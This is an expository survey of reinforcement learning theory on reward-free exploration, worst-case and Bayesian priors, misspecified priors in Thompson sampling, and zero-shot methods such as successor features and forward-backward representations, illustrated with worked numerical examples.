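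Leike proves that if exploration potential goes to zero, an agent that then switches to the policy it rates highest will act optimally in the limit. Any agent that learns to act optimally in every environment of the class must also bring exploration potential to zero, provided that each environment has a clearly unique optimal policy. Information gain lacks this second property, because an agent can act optimally without learning everything. In experiments with four-armed bandits, an agent that chose whichever arm would most reduce exploration potential also collected reward well, and its regret appeared to grow at the best possible rate. Leike adds that this strategy is generally not good at collecting reward in larger problems, where the agent moves between states.

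Exploration potential does not include the reward lost by exploring or the time that remains. Suppose the right door holds 10 coins with probability 0.1, and there are ten openings left. Exploration potential is 0.9 coins per opening, but a Bayes-optimal agent should leave the door shut, because trying it is worthwhile only if that probability is above about 0.13. Like the Bayes-optimal policy, the measure depends on a prior, and calculating it requires a reward function. An agent that has to explore before it learns its reward function must either average over the reward functions it might be given or prepare for the worst of them.

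## Worst-case guarantees when the reward is withheld

Preparing for the worst case is practical when the dynamics stay the same and only the reward function is unknown, but hopeless if an opponent can change everything about the task. Theorists have worked out how much exploration the first case requires.

The survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives practical examples of when exploration without a reward is useful. An engineer may want one robot arm to do dozens of jobs without exploring again for each. A regulator may want to judge a system by several safety criteria after the data have been collected, and medical researchers may reanalyse a drug trial for outcomes that nobody specified at the start. Designers often arrive at a reward function by trial and error, and repeating the exploration after every revision would be wasteful.

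### Exploring first and planning later

*Reward-Free Exploration for Reinforcement Learning* (Jin, Simchowitz and colleagues, 2020) sets out the standard protocol. The agent first explores for a number of episodes of H steps each, seeing which states it reaches but receiving no reward. Exploration then ends permanently, and the agent is given a reward function with values between 0 and 1. Using only its records, it must find a policy whose expected total reward is within ε of the best possible. Whoever picks the reward function may study the records first and choose the one for which the agent is worst prepared, and may do this any number of times. Algorithms are compared by the number of exploration episodes they need.

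Acting at random is not good enough. If a room lies at the end of 20 correct choices between two actions, and any mistake spoils the attempt, a random agent reaches it about once in a million episodes. Jin and colleagues' method has four steps:

1. *Learn to reach every state.* For each state and each step of the episode, the method makes up a reward function that pays 1 for being in that state at that step and nothing otherwise. An ordinary reinforcement learning algorithm then learns policies that get there about as often as possible.
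2. *Collect data.* The agent repeatedly picks one of these policies at random and follows it. When it reaches the state that the policy was aiming for, it chooses its action at random.
3. *Estimate the dynamics.* The agent counts how often each action in each state led to each next state.
4. *Plan.* When the reward function arrives, the agent computes a good policy for the estimated dynamics, as though they were the true ones.

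The method uses the real reward only in the last step. The first step still relies on a reward-maximizing algorithm, but it replaces the unknown reward function with a large set of artificial ones that together cover every state.

Some states are so hard to reach that the agent could never collect enough data about them. Jin and colleagues call a state *significant* if some policy reaches it with at least a small threshold probability, and ignore the rest. For an environment with 100 states, episodes of 10 steps and an allowed error of 0.1, the threshold is 5 in a million. Ignoring the other states accounts for at most half the allowed error, because no policy could have collected much reward there.

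If some policy would take a given action in a given significant state with probability P, the exploring agent does so with probability at least P/(2SAH), where S is the number of states and A the number of actions. With four actions in the example above, this bound is P/8000. A later policy therefore cannot depend heavily on a part of the environment that the agent neglected while exploring.

Ridel and Cohen (2026), in *Improved Bounds for Reward-Agnostic and Reward-Free Exploration*, replace the many separate searches in the first step with a single one. Their artificial reward for taking an action in a state is 1/(c + N), where N is the number of times the agent has already done so at that step of the episode and c is a constant. This is much like the curiosity bonuses that engineers add to a task's reward, but it applies only during a free period, so nobody has to decide how much it is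 worth relative to the task's reward.

### What it costs to prepare for every reward

Up to constant and logarithmic factors, an agent needs SAH³/ε² episodes to find a good policy for one known reward function. To be able to find a good policy for any reward function, it needs S²AH³/ε², which is S times as many.

To see where the extra factor comes from, suppose a lever drops the agent into one of 100 rooms, each with a probability of about one in a hundred, and the agent pulls it 10,000 times. If the agent knows which 50 rooms hold a coin, it only has to estimate how often the lever leads to a coin, and its estimate will typically be off by about half a percentage point. Now suppose an opponent who knows the true probabilities looks at the records and puts coins in the rooms that came up more often than expected. The errors then add up instead of cancelling, and the agent's estimate is about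 4 percentage points too high. Reducing that error to half a point takes about 60 times as many pulls, and this multiple grows in proportion to the number of rooms.

If someone instead fixes a thousand possible placements of the coins before the agent starts, nobody can fit the coins to the agent's errors. The largest error among the thousand will then usually be below 2 points. The number of pulls needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of placements. This is the idea behind *reward-agnostic exploration*, in which the reward function comes from a limited class fixed in advance. The leading term in the number of samples it needs is the same as for one known reward function.

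However, Ridel and Cohen's bound for a limited class has a second term, S²AH⁴/ε, which is the larger one unless ε is below 1/(SH). The table shows the bounds for S = 100, A = 4 and H = 10. These values are worst-case orders of magnitude, not forecasts.

| Reward function | Order of episodes needed | ε = 0.1 | ε = 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, known | SAH³/ε² | 40 million | 40 trillion |
| From a limited class | SAH³/ε² + S²AH⁴/ε | 4 billion | 44 trillion |
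| Any | S²AH³/ε² | 4 billion | 4,000 trillion |

At an error of 0.1, the bound for a limited class is no better than the bound for any reward function. It is lower only when the agent has to be extremely accurate. Even so, the bound is a large improvement on that of the previous algorithm with the same leading term, whose second term comes to about 2.6 × 10¹⁷ episodes at ε = 0.1. Ridel and Cohen also list an older algorithm that needs H⁵SA/ε² episodes and has no second term. That is fewer than the any-reward bound at every level of accuracy, but only if S is larger than H².

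The factor of S for arbitrary rewards is unavoidable. Jin and colleagues prove this with an environment in which the agent can walk to any of many levers, each of which leads to one of many rooms with almost equal probabilities. A reward function can make the agent's success depend on the exact probabilities at any one lever, so the agent has to learn them for every lever. Ridel and Cohen let the probabilities change from one step of the episode to the next and let the agent wait before setting out. The agent then has to learn separate probabilities for each step, which adds the last factor of H, so the lower bound matches the best known upper bound.

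### Problems in which knowing the reward does not help

These results treat every state as a separate entry in a table, so the agent learns nothing about one state from learning about another. Many problems have more structure. In a *linear* problem, each combination of state and action has d known numbers, called its features, and the reward and the probability of each next state are each a weighted sum of these features. The weights are unknown, but anything the agent learns about them applies to every state, even if there are infinitely many.

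Wagenmaker, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Reward-Free RL is No Harder Than Reward-Aware RL*, give an algorithm that prepares for every reward function in a linear problem with on the order of d²H⁵/ε² episodes, when ε is small. They also prove that even a single known reward function can require d²H²/ε² episodes. Both bounds grow as d², so the extra factor of S has no counterpart here. The powers of H differ, and Wagenmaker and colleagues suspect that neither is the best possible.

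The reason is that the problem is already hard with a single reward function. Consider a bandit in which each arm is a direction in d-dimensional space, and its average reward depends on how well it lines up with an unknown best direction. Each pull tests all d coordinates at once, but only weakly, so K pulls give about as much information on each coordinate as K/d tests of that coordinate alone. The error in each coordinate is then about √(d/K). The squared errors over all d coordinates add up to d²/K, so the total error is d/√K. Reducing this to ε takes d²/ε² pulls. Wagenmaker and colleagues show how to build the same difficulty into a problem where the agent knows the rewards but not the dynamics.

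So the gap closes because learning with a known reward requires more exploration, not because preparing for every reward requires little. A tabular problem is a linear problem with d = SA. For 100 states and four actions, d² is 160,000, while the tabular bounds are proportional to 400 for one reward function and 40,000 for all of them. In the worst linear problem, an agent with a known reward still has to learn nearly everything, whereas in problems with more separable parts it can leave most of them unexplored.

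### Spreading visits evenly

An approach that sounds simpler is to have the agent visit all states as evenly as it can. The usual objective is to maximise the entropy of the distribution of states it visits, which is highest when every state is equally likely.

Entropy is a rather insensitive measure of whether an agent has explored every state. With 100 states, visiting all of them equally often gives an entropy of 6.644 bits, while skipping one and visiting the other 99 equally often gives 6.629 bits. An algorithm within 0.02 bits of the maximum may therefore have no data on one state, and in the worst case the reward is in that state.

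Jin and colleagues analyzed how many episodes a maximum-entropy method that Elad Hazan and others had proposed would need in an environment with S states. They found that the method gives adequate coverage if its error is at most about 1/S. The number of episodes is proportional to S² divided by the cube of the error, so it grows as S⁵. Their own method grows as S², which for 100 states is smaller by a factor of a million. Jin and colleagues show only that S⁵ is enough, and say that a sharper analysis might lower it, although Ridel and Cohen describe it as a requirement.

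Ridel and Cohen use a different objective, which penalises neglect much more heavily. Let μ(x) be the probability that the exploring agent encounters x, where x is a particular state, action and step of the episode. The ideal exploration policy maximises the sum of log μ(x) over all x, which falls to minus infinity if the agent ignores anything it could have reached. At the maximum μ*, mixing in a little of any other policy π cannot raise the sum. This means that

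Σₓ [ μ^π(x) − μ*(x) ] / μ*(x) ≤ 0, and therefore Σₓ μ^π(x) / μ*(x) ≤ SAH

The second inequality again guarantees that no policy relies heavily on what the data leave out. An agent that doesn't know the dynamics cannot compute this ideal policy directly, but Ridel and Cohen prove that it can come close by using their shrinking artificial rewards.

### Searching without a memory

So far the opponent has chosen the reward function after seeing the data. *Unsupervised Meta-Learning for Reinforcement Learning* (Gupta, Eysenbach and colleagues, 2018) studies how an agent should search when it knows the environment but has to find the reward by trial and error. In the simplest case, the dynamics are deterministic and one state is the goal. At the end of each episode, the agent learns only whether its final state was the goal. Once it has found the goal, it returns there in every later episode.

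Gupta and colleagues restrict the analysis to searchers that keep no memory of failed attempts. Such a searcher ends each episode in state s with a fixed probability ρ(s), so it needs 1/ρ(s) tries on average if s is the goal. If the goal is s with probability p(s), the expected number of tries is

Σₛ p(s) / ρ(s)

At the minimum, shifting a little probability from one state to another must make no difference. This requires p(s)/ρ(s)² to be the same for every state, so the best ρ(s) is proportional to the square root of p(s).

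For example, suppose the goal is behind the left door with probability 0.9 and behind the right door with probability 0.1. The square roots of these probabilities are in the ratio three to one, so the agent should try the left door 75 per cent of the time and the right door 25 per cent. It then needs 0.9/0.75 + 0.1/0.25 = 1.6 tries on average. If it tries both doors equally often, it needs 2. It also needs 2 if it matches the probabilities and tries the left door 90 per cent of the time, because it then takes ten tries on average when the goal is on the right.

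The square-root rule depends on having the right probabilities. If the true probabilities are the reverse of those the agent assumes, it needs 0.1/0.75 + 0.9/0.25 = 3.73 tries on average. An agent that visits both doors equally often needs an average of 2, wherever the goal is. Any other rule visits one door less than half the time, and takes more than 2 tries on average if the goal is there. Visiting the doors equally often therefore minimises the worst-case average for this kind of searcher, and the same argument works for any number of states.

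An agent that remembers which door it has tried needs at most two attempts. If it starts with the likelier door, it needs 1.1 on average, or 1.9 if the probabilities are reversed. If it starts with a door at random, it needs 1.5 in either case. The square-root rule no longer applies, because an agent that remembers its failures won't repeat them. With 100 doors, the strategy that minimizes the worst-case average needs 100 tries without memory and 50.5 with it. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the best way of exploring may be quite different with memory, or with informative rewards along the way.

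"Even" also depends on how one divides the world into states, which is the difficulty that Thorstad raised about counting reward functions.

Gupta and colleagues mention the no-free-lunch theorems as a reason to doubt that any generic scheme could help with real tasks. They reply that the dynamics stay the same across tasks, which is a lot to know in advance. They tested the idea in three simulated environments: a point that moves on a plane, a two-legged runner and a four-legged walker. A program first invented practice tasks without seeing any real reward, and the agent then trained on them. It learned new tasks faster than an agent that started from scratch or one that had first trained to seek novelty. Except with the four-legged walker, it also did about as well in the end as an agent trained on hand-designed tasks. Practice tasks from a randomly initialised neural network also helped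 in two of the three environments, which suggests that much of the benefit came from practising in the same environment.

### Skills as a starting point

The program that invented the practice tasks is an example of *unsupervised skill discovery*. It learns a set of policies, called skills, that are as easy as possible to tell apart by the states they visit. Formally, it maximises the information that a visited state gives about which skill the agent is following. The designer hopes that once a reward function is given, one of the skills will suit it with little or no adjustment.

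*The Information Geometry of Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (Eysenbach, Salakhutdinov and Levine, 2021) shows that the second hope is better founded than the first. It describes each policy by the share of time it spends in each state. An opponent picks a reward function, and the agent adapts its behaviour to it, with a penalty that grows with the distance between the old and new distributions over states. The best starting point against the worst reward function is the skills' average state distribution. Pushing the skills apart puts this average as near as possible to the most distant behaviour the agent might need.

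The cost of adapting is idealised because it assumes that the agent can move directly from one distribution over states to another, without having to discover which actions produce the change. Eysenbach and colleagues call this a very strong hypothetical learning algorithm. The theorem therefore explains why such pretraining might help, but does not guarantee that it will.

The skills cover very few of the policies that are best for some reward function. Each skill is one of these policies, but under a mild technical condition, an environment with S states has at most S distinct skills, however many the designer asks for. With A actions, there can be up to A^S such policies. For example, ten states and two actions allow at most ten skills but as many as 1,024 policies.

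Skill discovery can miss a useful policy. Suppose three rooms are in a row, and the agent can follow any of three policies. The first spends 80 per cent of its time in the left room and 10 per cent in each of the others, and the second does the same for the right room. The third spends 30 per cent in the middle room and 35 per cent on each side. Skill discovery keeps only the first two. Their average is 45, 10 and 45 per cent, and each has a KL divergence of 0.45 bits from it. The third policy's divergence is only 0.22 bits, so adding it would make the set less distinctive. But if the reward is in the middle room, the third policy earns three times as much as either skill. In 2021 Eysenbach and colleagues knew of no algorithm that finds every policy of this kind.

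### The conditions behind the guarantees

All of these results assume that the dynamics stay fixed between exploration and use, and that the class of tasks is bounded. In the tabular results, the agent has a finite list of states and actions, and the reward at each step lies between 0 and 1. If an unlisted feature of the environment later matters, such as the colour of the doors, the agent may have ignored it while exploring.

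The most important condition is that the reward lost during exploration doesn't matter. The bounds measure only the number of episodes, so an agent can use four billion of them and still satisfy the guarantee. That is reasonable for a simulator or a robot in a padded laboratory, but not if each episode is a patient's treatment or the agent has only a few thousand episodes in all.

Each episode also restarts from the beginning, which removes traps almost entirely, because a door that locks behind the agent can confine it only until the episode ends. Jin and colleagues' first step trains policies to reach each state as reliably as possible, including the bottom of the lift shaft. An agent with only one life would be very unwise to do this, and a Bayes-optimal one with a sensible prior would avoid it.

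Within these limits, the results show that a single exploration strategy can work for every reward function. It explores more than almost any particular reward function requires, by a factor of S in the tabular case.

### The prior behind a worst-case choice

A policy chosen for its worst-case guarantee is typically Bayes-optimal for a particular prior, even though it can be chosen without specifying how likely each task is. Statisticians call this prior the *least favourable prior* because it is the one under which the lowest achievable expected regret is highest.

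Kleine Buening, Dimitrakakis and colleagues (2023), in *Minimax-Bayes Reinforcement Learning*, describe a game in which the agent chooses a policy and nature chooses a prior, without either seeing the other's choice. They measure regret and not reward, because nature could otherwise win by choosing tasks in which there is nothing to gain. For a finite set of tasks with a known reward function and a finite horizon, they prove that

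min over policies of the worst-case regret = max over priors of the lowest expected regret

The left side is the lowest worst-case regret the agent can guarantee with no prior. The right side is the expected regret of a Bayes-optimal agent under the least favourable prior. Because the two are equal, the policy that achieves the worst-case guarantee must be one of the Bayes-optimal policies for that prior.

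In the two-door corridor with ten openings, an agent that never tries the right door loses 40 coins if that door holds 10, and an agent that tries it first loses 6 if it is empty. If the agent tries it first with probability q, its expected regret is 40(1 − q) in the first case and 6q in the second. These are equal at q = 20/23, or about 0.87, where the worst-case regret is about 5.2 coins, slightly less than the 6 coins from always trying the door.

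Suppose nature makes the right door good with probability p. Never trying it then has an expected regret of 40p, and trying it has 6(1 − p). The agent picks the option with the smaller regret, so its expected regret is highest when the two are equal, at p = 3/23, or about 0.13. The expected regret there is again 5.2 coins. A Bayesian with ten openings left is indifferent about trying the door at this same p. Under this prior, trying, not trying and any mixture of the two are all optimal, but only the mixture with q = 20/23 also minimizes the worst-case regret.

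The least favourable prior depends on the rewards. If the good door holds 7 coins instead of 10, never trying it loses only 10 coins over ten openings, and the least favourable probability rises from 0.13 to 0.375. An agent that always plans for the worst case is therefore not equally inclined to try every door. Kleine Buening and colleagues likewise find that the worst-case prior varies between settings. It often differs from the uniform prior that people tend to use when they have no information, and policies designed for it are more robust than policies designed for a uniform one.

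In Gupta and colleagues' search problem, however, the least favourable prior is uniform, so the best searcher for an unknown distribution of goals is also the best searcher for equally likely goals. They therefore train an agent on evenly spread goals instead of working out a worst-case policy by hand.

Bongole, Gouverneur and colleagues (2024), in *Information-Theoretic Minimax Regret Bounds for Reinforcement Learning based on Duality*, extend the equality to random rewards. They also extend it to continuous states and actions, if the set of possible tasks is compact and regret is bounded and changes smoothly enough from one task to the next. The equality implies that if the best policy for each prior has expected regret below the same limit, then a single policy keeps its regret below that limit in every task. Bongole and colleagues use this to derive worst-case bounds from known results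 about Thompson sampling.

The *complete-class theorem*, which the statistician Abraham Wald proved in the 1940s, goes further because it isn't limited to the worst-case criterion. A policy is *admissible*, or Pareto optimal, if no other policy does at least as well in every task and better in at least one. The theorem implies that, for a finite list of tasks of the kind above, every admissible policy is Bayes-optimal under some prior. For infinite classes of tasks, one generally has to include limits of Bayes-optimal policies too.

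With two tasks, each policy can be plotted as a point whose coordinates are its average scores in those tasks. Since the agent can choose at random between policies, the points fill a convex region. An admissible policy lies on the upper right edge, where a straight line can be drawn through its point with the whole region on one side. The slope of the line gives the relative weights of the two tasks. Under a prior with those weights, no policy has a higher average score than the admissible one.

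If a designer rejects priors and uses some other rule, the agent either behaves as though it had a prior or gives up reward in some task and gains nothing in any other. Suppose the right door holds either 5 coins or 3, and an agent opens it out of curiosity instead of taking 6 from the left door. It loses coins in both tasks, so its curiosity is inadmissible and no prior over the tasks makes its behaviour optimal. If the same agent opens the door during a free period, before anyone has told it what coins are worth, it loses nothing, and what it learns may be useful for some later reward function. Reward-independent curiosity can therefore be admissible during a free period.

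Wald's theorem doesn't determine which prior to choose. It also does little to narrow the choice of policies when the class of tasks is too broad. Leike and Hutter showed that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, so admissibility excludes none of them.

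## The gains and costs of a very broad or mistaken prior

Wald's theorem does not single out a prior, so a designer could choose one broad enough to cover any task the agent might meet. Whether this works depends on how much the agent loses when its prior is wrong and how much it loses by spreading its prior widely.

### A slightly wrong prior

Suppose an agent uses Thompson sampling and draws a new candidate task at each step. Its prior is P′, but its tasks actually come from a different distribution, P. Simchowitz, Tosh and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian decision-making under misspecified priors with applications to meta-learning*, limit how much reward this mistake can cost. They measure the mistake by the *total-variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that the two priors give to any set of tasks:

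TV(P, P′) = max over sets E of | P(E) − P′(E) |

The distance is 0 for identical priors and 1 for priors with no task in common. If one prior gives a probability of 0.50 that the right door is good and the other gives 0.49, the distance is 0.01.

Compared with Thompson sampling under the correct prior, the agent loses at most

2H² · TV(P, P′) · B

where H is the number of steps and B is the largest possible gap between the average rewards of the best and worst arms. If rewards lie between 0 and 1 and the distance is 0.01, the bound is 2 at H = 10, when the agent could lose at most 10. At H = 100 the bound is 200, which is useless because the agent cannot lose more than 100. In general, the bound is uninformative once 2H · TV reaches 1. Rescaling the rewards does not help, because it changes the bound and the largest possible loss by the same factor.

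The bound comes from comparing two agents on the same task, one with each prior, with their random draws matched so that they agree as often as possible. Until they first choose differently, they see the same rewards, and at each step the probability that they choose differently is at most the distance between their current beliefs. Evidence can increase this distance. For example, priors of 0.01 and 0.02 become 0.50 and 0.67 after evidence that multiplies the odds by 99. But such strong evidence is rare, and Simchowitz and colleagues prove that the distance between the beliefs is, on average, at most twice the distance between the priors. The probability that the agents ever choose differently is therefore at most 2H · TV. Once they do, one can fall behind the other by at most B per step for at most H steps.

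The bound is tight up to a constant factor. In Simchowitz and colleagues' worst case, one of many doors holds a coin every time and the others hold almost nothing. An extra door has a small probability ε of being the best. Otherwise it holds a tiny amount whose size reveals which door is best. An agent with the correct prior tries the extra door with probability ε at each step, in case it is the best, and from then on knows which door to choose. This gains about εH²/2 on average. An agent whose prior rules out the extra door as the best never tries it and finds almost nothing, although the two priors are only ε apart.

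Thompson sampling never opens a door to gain information, so it benefits from the extra door only by accident. A Bayes-optimal agent would open the extra door first under either prior.

The bound also holds, multiplied by n, for any method whose choice probabilities change by at most n times as much as its beliefs do. This includes every method that chooses by drawing n candidate tasks, and a sampled version of the *knowledge gradient*, which looks one step ahead. The result extends beyond bandits to tasks with changing and partly hidden states. It does not cover methods whose choices can change abruptly after a small change in belief, such as exact Bayes-optimal planning. For example, with ten openings left in the two-door corridor, the optimal choice flips when the probability of a good door passes 0.13.

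However, an exact planner's loss from using the wrong prior has its own bound. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, moving from one prior to the other changes the expected total reward of any fixed policy by at most H · TV. The planner's policy maximizes the expected total under the wrong prior, so under the correct prior it falls short of the best policy by at most 2H · TV. The table compares the two bounds for a distance of 0.01.

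| Steps | Largest possible loss | Bound for Thompson sampling | Bound for exact planning |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10 | 2 | 0.2 |
| 50 | 50 | 50 | 1 |
| 100 | 100 | 200 | 2 |

Actual losses are often much smaller than the bound. In the two-door corridor with ten openings, where the largest gap between the doors is 6 coins, the bound for Thompson sampling is 12 coins. A Thompson sampling agent that uses a probability of 0.49 when the correct one is 0.50 loses about 0.08 coins. An exact planner loses nothing, because it tries the right door first with either probability.

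### Broad is not the same as nearly right

These bounds are reassuring when the prior is almost correct, but a broad prior usually isn't. If the agent considers a thousand tasks equally likely and only ten of them occur, the distance between its prior and the correct one is 0.99, and neither bound is informative.

Over a very long run, a prior that gives the truth a little weight is often good enough, because enough evidence accumulates to outweigh the prior. Simchowitz and colleagues point out that many applications are too short for this. A news site, for instance, can recommend only a few articles before the visitor leaves.

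The less weight a prior gives the true model, the longer the evidence takes to correct it. Liu and Li (2015), in *On the Prior Sensitivity of Thompson Sampling*, study a simple case where the prior gives the true model weight p. Over T steps, worst-case regret is of order √(T/p) when p is small and √((1 − p)T) when p is close to 1, and they prove that neither rate can be improved. Ignoring constants, worst-case regret is 10√T when the true model has a weight of 1 per cent and 0.1√T, a hundred times less, when it has a weight of 99 per cent.

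A broad prior increases regret even when tasks really do vary as much as it assumes. Bubeck and Liu (2013), in *Prior-free and prior-dependent regret bounds for Thompson Sampling*, prove that the expected regret of Thompson sampling over n pulls of K arms is at most 14√(nK) for any prior, provided that tasks are drawn from it. With ten arms and a million pulls, this bound is about 44,000, or 4 per cent of the largest possible regret. With only a thousand pulls, it is about 1,400, which is more than the largest possible regret of 1,000. For some priors, every algorithm has an expected regret of at least √(nK)/20, so regret must keep growing as n increases.

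Bubeck and Liu also consider a much more informative prior, under which the agent knows the best arm's average reward and a minimum gap between it and the other arms' average rewards. The agent can then recognise the best arm when it finds it, and its regret stays below a fixed limit however long it plays.

A broad prior can also leave out useful connections between options. Simchowitz and colleagues simulated a bandit with six arms in two groups of three, where arms in the same group tended to be good or bad together. Each task lasted ten pulls. An agent that treated the arms as independent had to learn about each one separately, which is hard to do in ten pulls. Another agent used its first 5,000 tasks to estimate both the average reward of each arm and the connections between arms, and then did about as well as an agent given the correct prior. An agent that learned only the averages did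 much worse than both.

An agent can estimate a prior from experience in this way instead of choosing a broad one, but it needs many tasks to do so. In Simchowitz and colleagues' guarantees, the number of tasks grows with the square of the number of arms if the arms are independent, and with the fourth power if the agent also has to learn how they are connected. In both cases, halving the error in the prior takes four times as many tasks.

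### Priors over reward functions

A broad prior might have fewer drawbacks when only the reward function varies, because the agent can learn the dynamics once and prepare behaviour for many possible rewards. Researchers call an agent trained without rewards to learn many behaviours a *behaviour foundation model*. Given a reward function, the agent computes a short list of numbers, z, and uses it to select one of the policies it has already learned. This is *zero-shot* reinforcement learning, because the agent needs no practice on the new task.

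No agent can store a separate policy for every conceivable reward function, so many of them have to share a policy. The best way to group reward functions depends on which ones are likely. Ollivier (2025), in *Tackling the Zero-Shot RL Loss Directly*, considers several priors intended to build in as few assumptions as possible. Below, E is an average over the states in the training data.

- *White noise* gives each reward function r a probability proportional to exp(−½ E[r(s)²]). The reward in one state reveals nothing about the reward in any other.
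- The *smooth* or Dirichlet prior uses exp(−½ {E[(r(s) − r(s′))²] + αE[r(s)²]}), where s′ is the state that follows s in the data and α is a small constant. States that are one step apart tend to have similar rewards.
- The *sparse-goal* prior picks one state at random from the data and puts all the reward there. A variant scatters several rewards of random size and sign.

Even white noise is not a neutral prior, because it depends on how the data were collected. Its formula weights each state by how often it appears in the data, so rarer states tend to have more extreme rewards. The reward of a state that makes up 1 per cent of the data has a standard deviation of 10, compared with 2 for a state that makes up 25 per cent.

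### The prior inside successor features

One of the main zero-shot methods appears to need no prior. It describes each state s by a list of d numbers, its *features* φ(s). For each policy, the agent learns its *successor features*, the discounted total of each feature that it will encounter if it follows that policy. If the reward is a weighted sum of features, r(s) = z · φ(s), the policy's score is the same weighted sum of its successor features. The agent can then score a policy for a new reward function without further experience. For any other reward function, it takes the weights that fit best,

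z = ( E[φφᵀ] )⁻¹ E[rφ]

which is the usual least-squares formula, and follows the best policy for the fitted reward.

Ollivier proves that, for given features, this procedure is optimal on average under the white-noise prior. Reward functions that lead to the same z all get the same policy. A policy's score is a sum of rewards, so its average score over these functions equals its score on their average. The best shared policy is therefore the optimal policy for the average reward function, which under white noise is the fitted reward.

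With a different prior, the same information can lead to different behaviour. Suppose there are four rooms in a row, and the agent can walk to any of them and stay. From its two features, it knows only that the average reward is 0 in the left pair and 6 in the right pair. Under white noise, its best guess for the four rooms is 0, 0, 6 and 6, so the two rooms on the right look equally good. Under the smooth prior, with α close to zero, its best guess is −1, 1, 5 and 7, because the third room's reward should be similar to the second's. The agent should then go to the fourth room.

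Another method, VISR, learns its own features by combining successor features with unsupervised skill discovery. Although VISR was not designed around a distribution of rewards, Ollivier shows that it also nearly maximises average performance under white noise, apart from a difference in scaling.

### Broad preparation without exploration

Although the agent is prepared for a wide range of reward functions, the policies in this setting do not explore, because the agent receives the reward function before it acts and the dynamics are the ones it trained on. Each policy is optimal for one particular reward function. If the best state is reachable, the agent goes straight there and stays.

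This is optimal if the reward function is fully specified and the agent cannot adjust its policy afterwards. Otherwise it can work poorly. Suppose the two rooms on the right hold 2 and 10 coins per step. The agent knows that they average 6, picks one, and stays there whatever it finds. An agent that learned from its rewards would move next door if it was getting only 2. Ollivier recommends meta-reinforcement learning when the agent still has to learn about the reward while acting.

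The agent must explore during training, but this exploration is separate from the part of the method that optimises for the prior. Touati and Ollivier (2021), in *Learning One Representation to Optimize All Rewards*, state that their zero-shot method "does not solve exploration" and assumes a good exploration strategy. In some experiments, they collected data by following policies for randomly chosen reward functions.

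A broad prior over reward functions leads an agent to explore only if the agent starts out uncertain about the reward and can learn about it by acting. If the reward is known from the start, training on varied reward functions just gives the agent more learned policies to choose from.

### Looking at two rooms out of a hundred

Features that are best for one supposedly uninformative prior can be nearly useless for another. Ollivier analyses an agent that can reach any state and stay there, values rewards far in the future, and has only one feature. For any Gaussian prior, including white noise and the smooth prior, the best feature is zero everywhere except in two states. In effect, the agent compares the rewards in those two states, goes to the better one, and ignores all other states.

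For example, suppose there are a hundred rooms with independent rewards that have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. An agent that compares two rooms and goes to the better one gets 0.56 per step on average. An agent that compares the average rewards of the left and right fifty rooms, then goes to a room in the better half, gets only 0.08, because averaging hides most of the differences between rooms. Under the smooth prior, the only change is that the two rooms compared should be further apart, since neighbouring rooms have similar rewards and comparing them would reveal little.

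Now suppose the reward is always a single coin in one of the hundred rooms. The two-room feature misses it 98 per cent of the time, while a single feature that gives each room a different number always identifies the right room. But under white noise, that feature would mix all the rewards into one sum, and an agent could learn little from it about any particular room.

Ollivier sees the narrow features as a sign that Gaussian priors do not match the tasks people care about, and suggests mixing priors. This is easy in training, because each step can use a prior picked at random. It is unclear how far mixing solves the problem, and someone still has to choose the proportions. Another option is to penalise differences in performance between tasks. Under a white-noise prior, this makes the agent spread its time over more states, which lowers average reward somewhat but also reduces risk.

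### More rewards than the agent can represent

Touati and Ollivier's method, the *forward-backward representation*, learns its features from the dynamics. For each pair of a state and an action, it learns two lists of d numbers, F and B. Their product approximates how much discounted time the agent will spend at (s′, a′) if it starts from (s, a) and follows policy π_z:

F(s, a, z) · B(s′, a′) ≈ M(s, a, s′, a′) / ρ(s′, a′)

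Here M is the discounted time and ρ is the share of the data at (s′, a′). When a reward function arrives, the agent computes z = E[r · B] and, in each state, takes the action with the highest F · z. If the approximation were exact, F · z would be the policy's true value for that reward. The policy would then be optimal, because in every state it would take the best action according to its own value. Touati and Ollivier prove this for every bounded reward function.

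The condition is very demanding because an exact representation needs at least as many dimensions as there are state-action pairs, as Zheng, Jayanth and Eysenbach (2026) show in *Can We Really Learn One Representation to Optimize All Rewards?* With N pairs, the values of M for a given policy form an N × N table. This table is proportional to (I − γP)⁻¹, where P is the table of one-step transition probabilities. Since M has an inverse, its *rank* is N, which means that no row is a linear combination of the others. But F has only d columns and B only d rows, so the rank of their product is at most d, and the two sides of the condition can match only if d is at least N. A ten-by-ten grid with four actions needs 400 dimensions, and a continuous environment needs infinitely many.

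With fewer dimensions, some non-zero reward functions produce z = 0. In the four-room example, a summary that contains only the averages of the two pairs is the same for rewards of 0, 0, 10 and −10 as for no reward. The agent predicts a value of zero, although it could get 10 per step in the third room. Multiplying these rewards by a thousand leaves the prediction at zero and makes the error a thousand times larger. Zheng and colleagues use this scaling to prove that value errors can be arbitrarily large.

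The errors are unlimited only because the rewards are unlimited. If rewards must lie between 0 and 1, the error per step is limited, but the agent can still choose badly. Swapping the rewards of the last two rooms also gives z = 0, so the agent follows the same policy in both cases, and no single policy is optimal for both.

Touati and Ollivier acknowledged this limitation, noting that their method treats any reward uncorrelated with B as zero. In a simulated maze, an agent with a 25-dimensional representation often stopped just beside its goal because the representation blurred nearby states together. With 75 dimensions, the blurring was much weaker. They expect a small representation to capture smooth, long-range rewards first and lose local detail. Limited capacity therefore acts like a prior in favour of smooth rewards, even if the designer wanted to treat all reward functions alike.

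But a small representation can be enough for a restricted class of tasks. About a hundred dimensions let their agent navigate in the video game *Ms. Pac-Man* from screen images, and they argue that 2n dimensions are enough for navigation on an n-dimensional grid. If the designer knows that rewards will depend only on the agent's position, B can ignore everything else. The agent is then somewhat less general but more accurate on the tasks it is likely to face.

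### What a simpler method gained

Besides the limited capacity, there is a difficulty in training: F has to predict the results of policies that F itself defines, so the target changes whenever F does. Zheng and colleagues show that the standard proof of convergence does not apply, and leave open whether the method converges. In an environment with three states and three actions, the method still had clear errors after 100,000 training steps.

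Their alternative, one-step forward-backward learning, predicts the results of only the fixed policy that produced the data. For each new reward function, it then chooses the actions that would be best if the agent returned to that policy afterwards. In the small environment, its errors fell below one in ten million within 40,000 steps. However, the value of a fixed policy is an easier target than the optimal value, so accurate predictions do not guarantee optimal behaviour on tasks that require several rounds of improvement.

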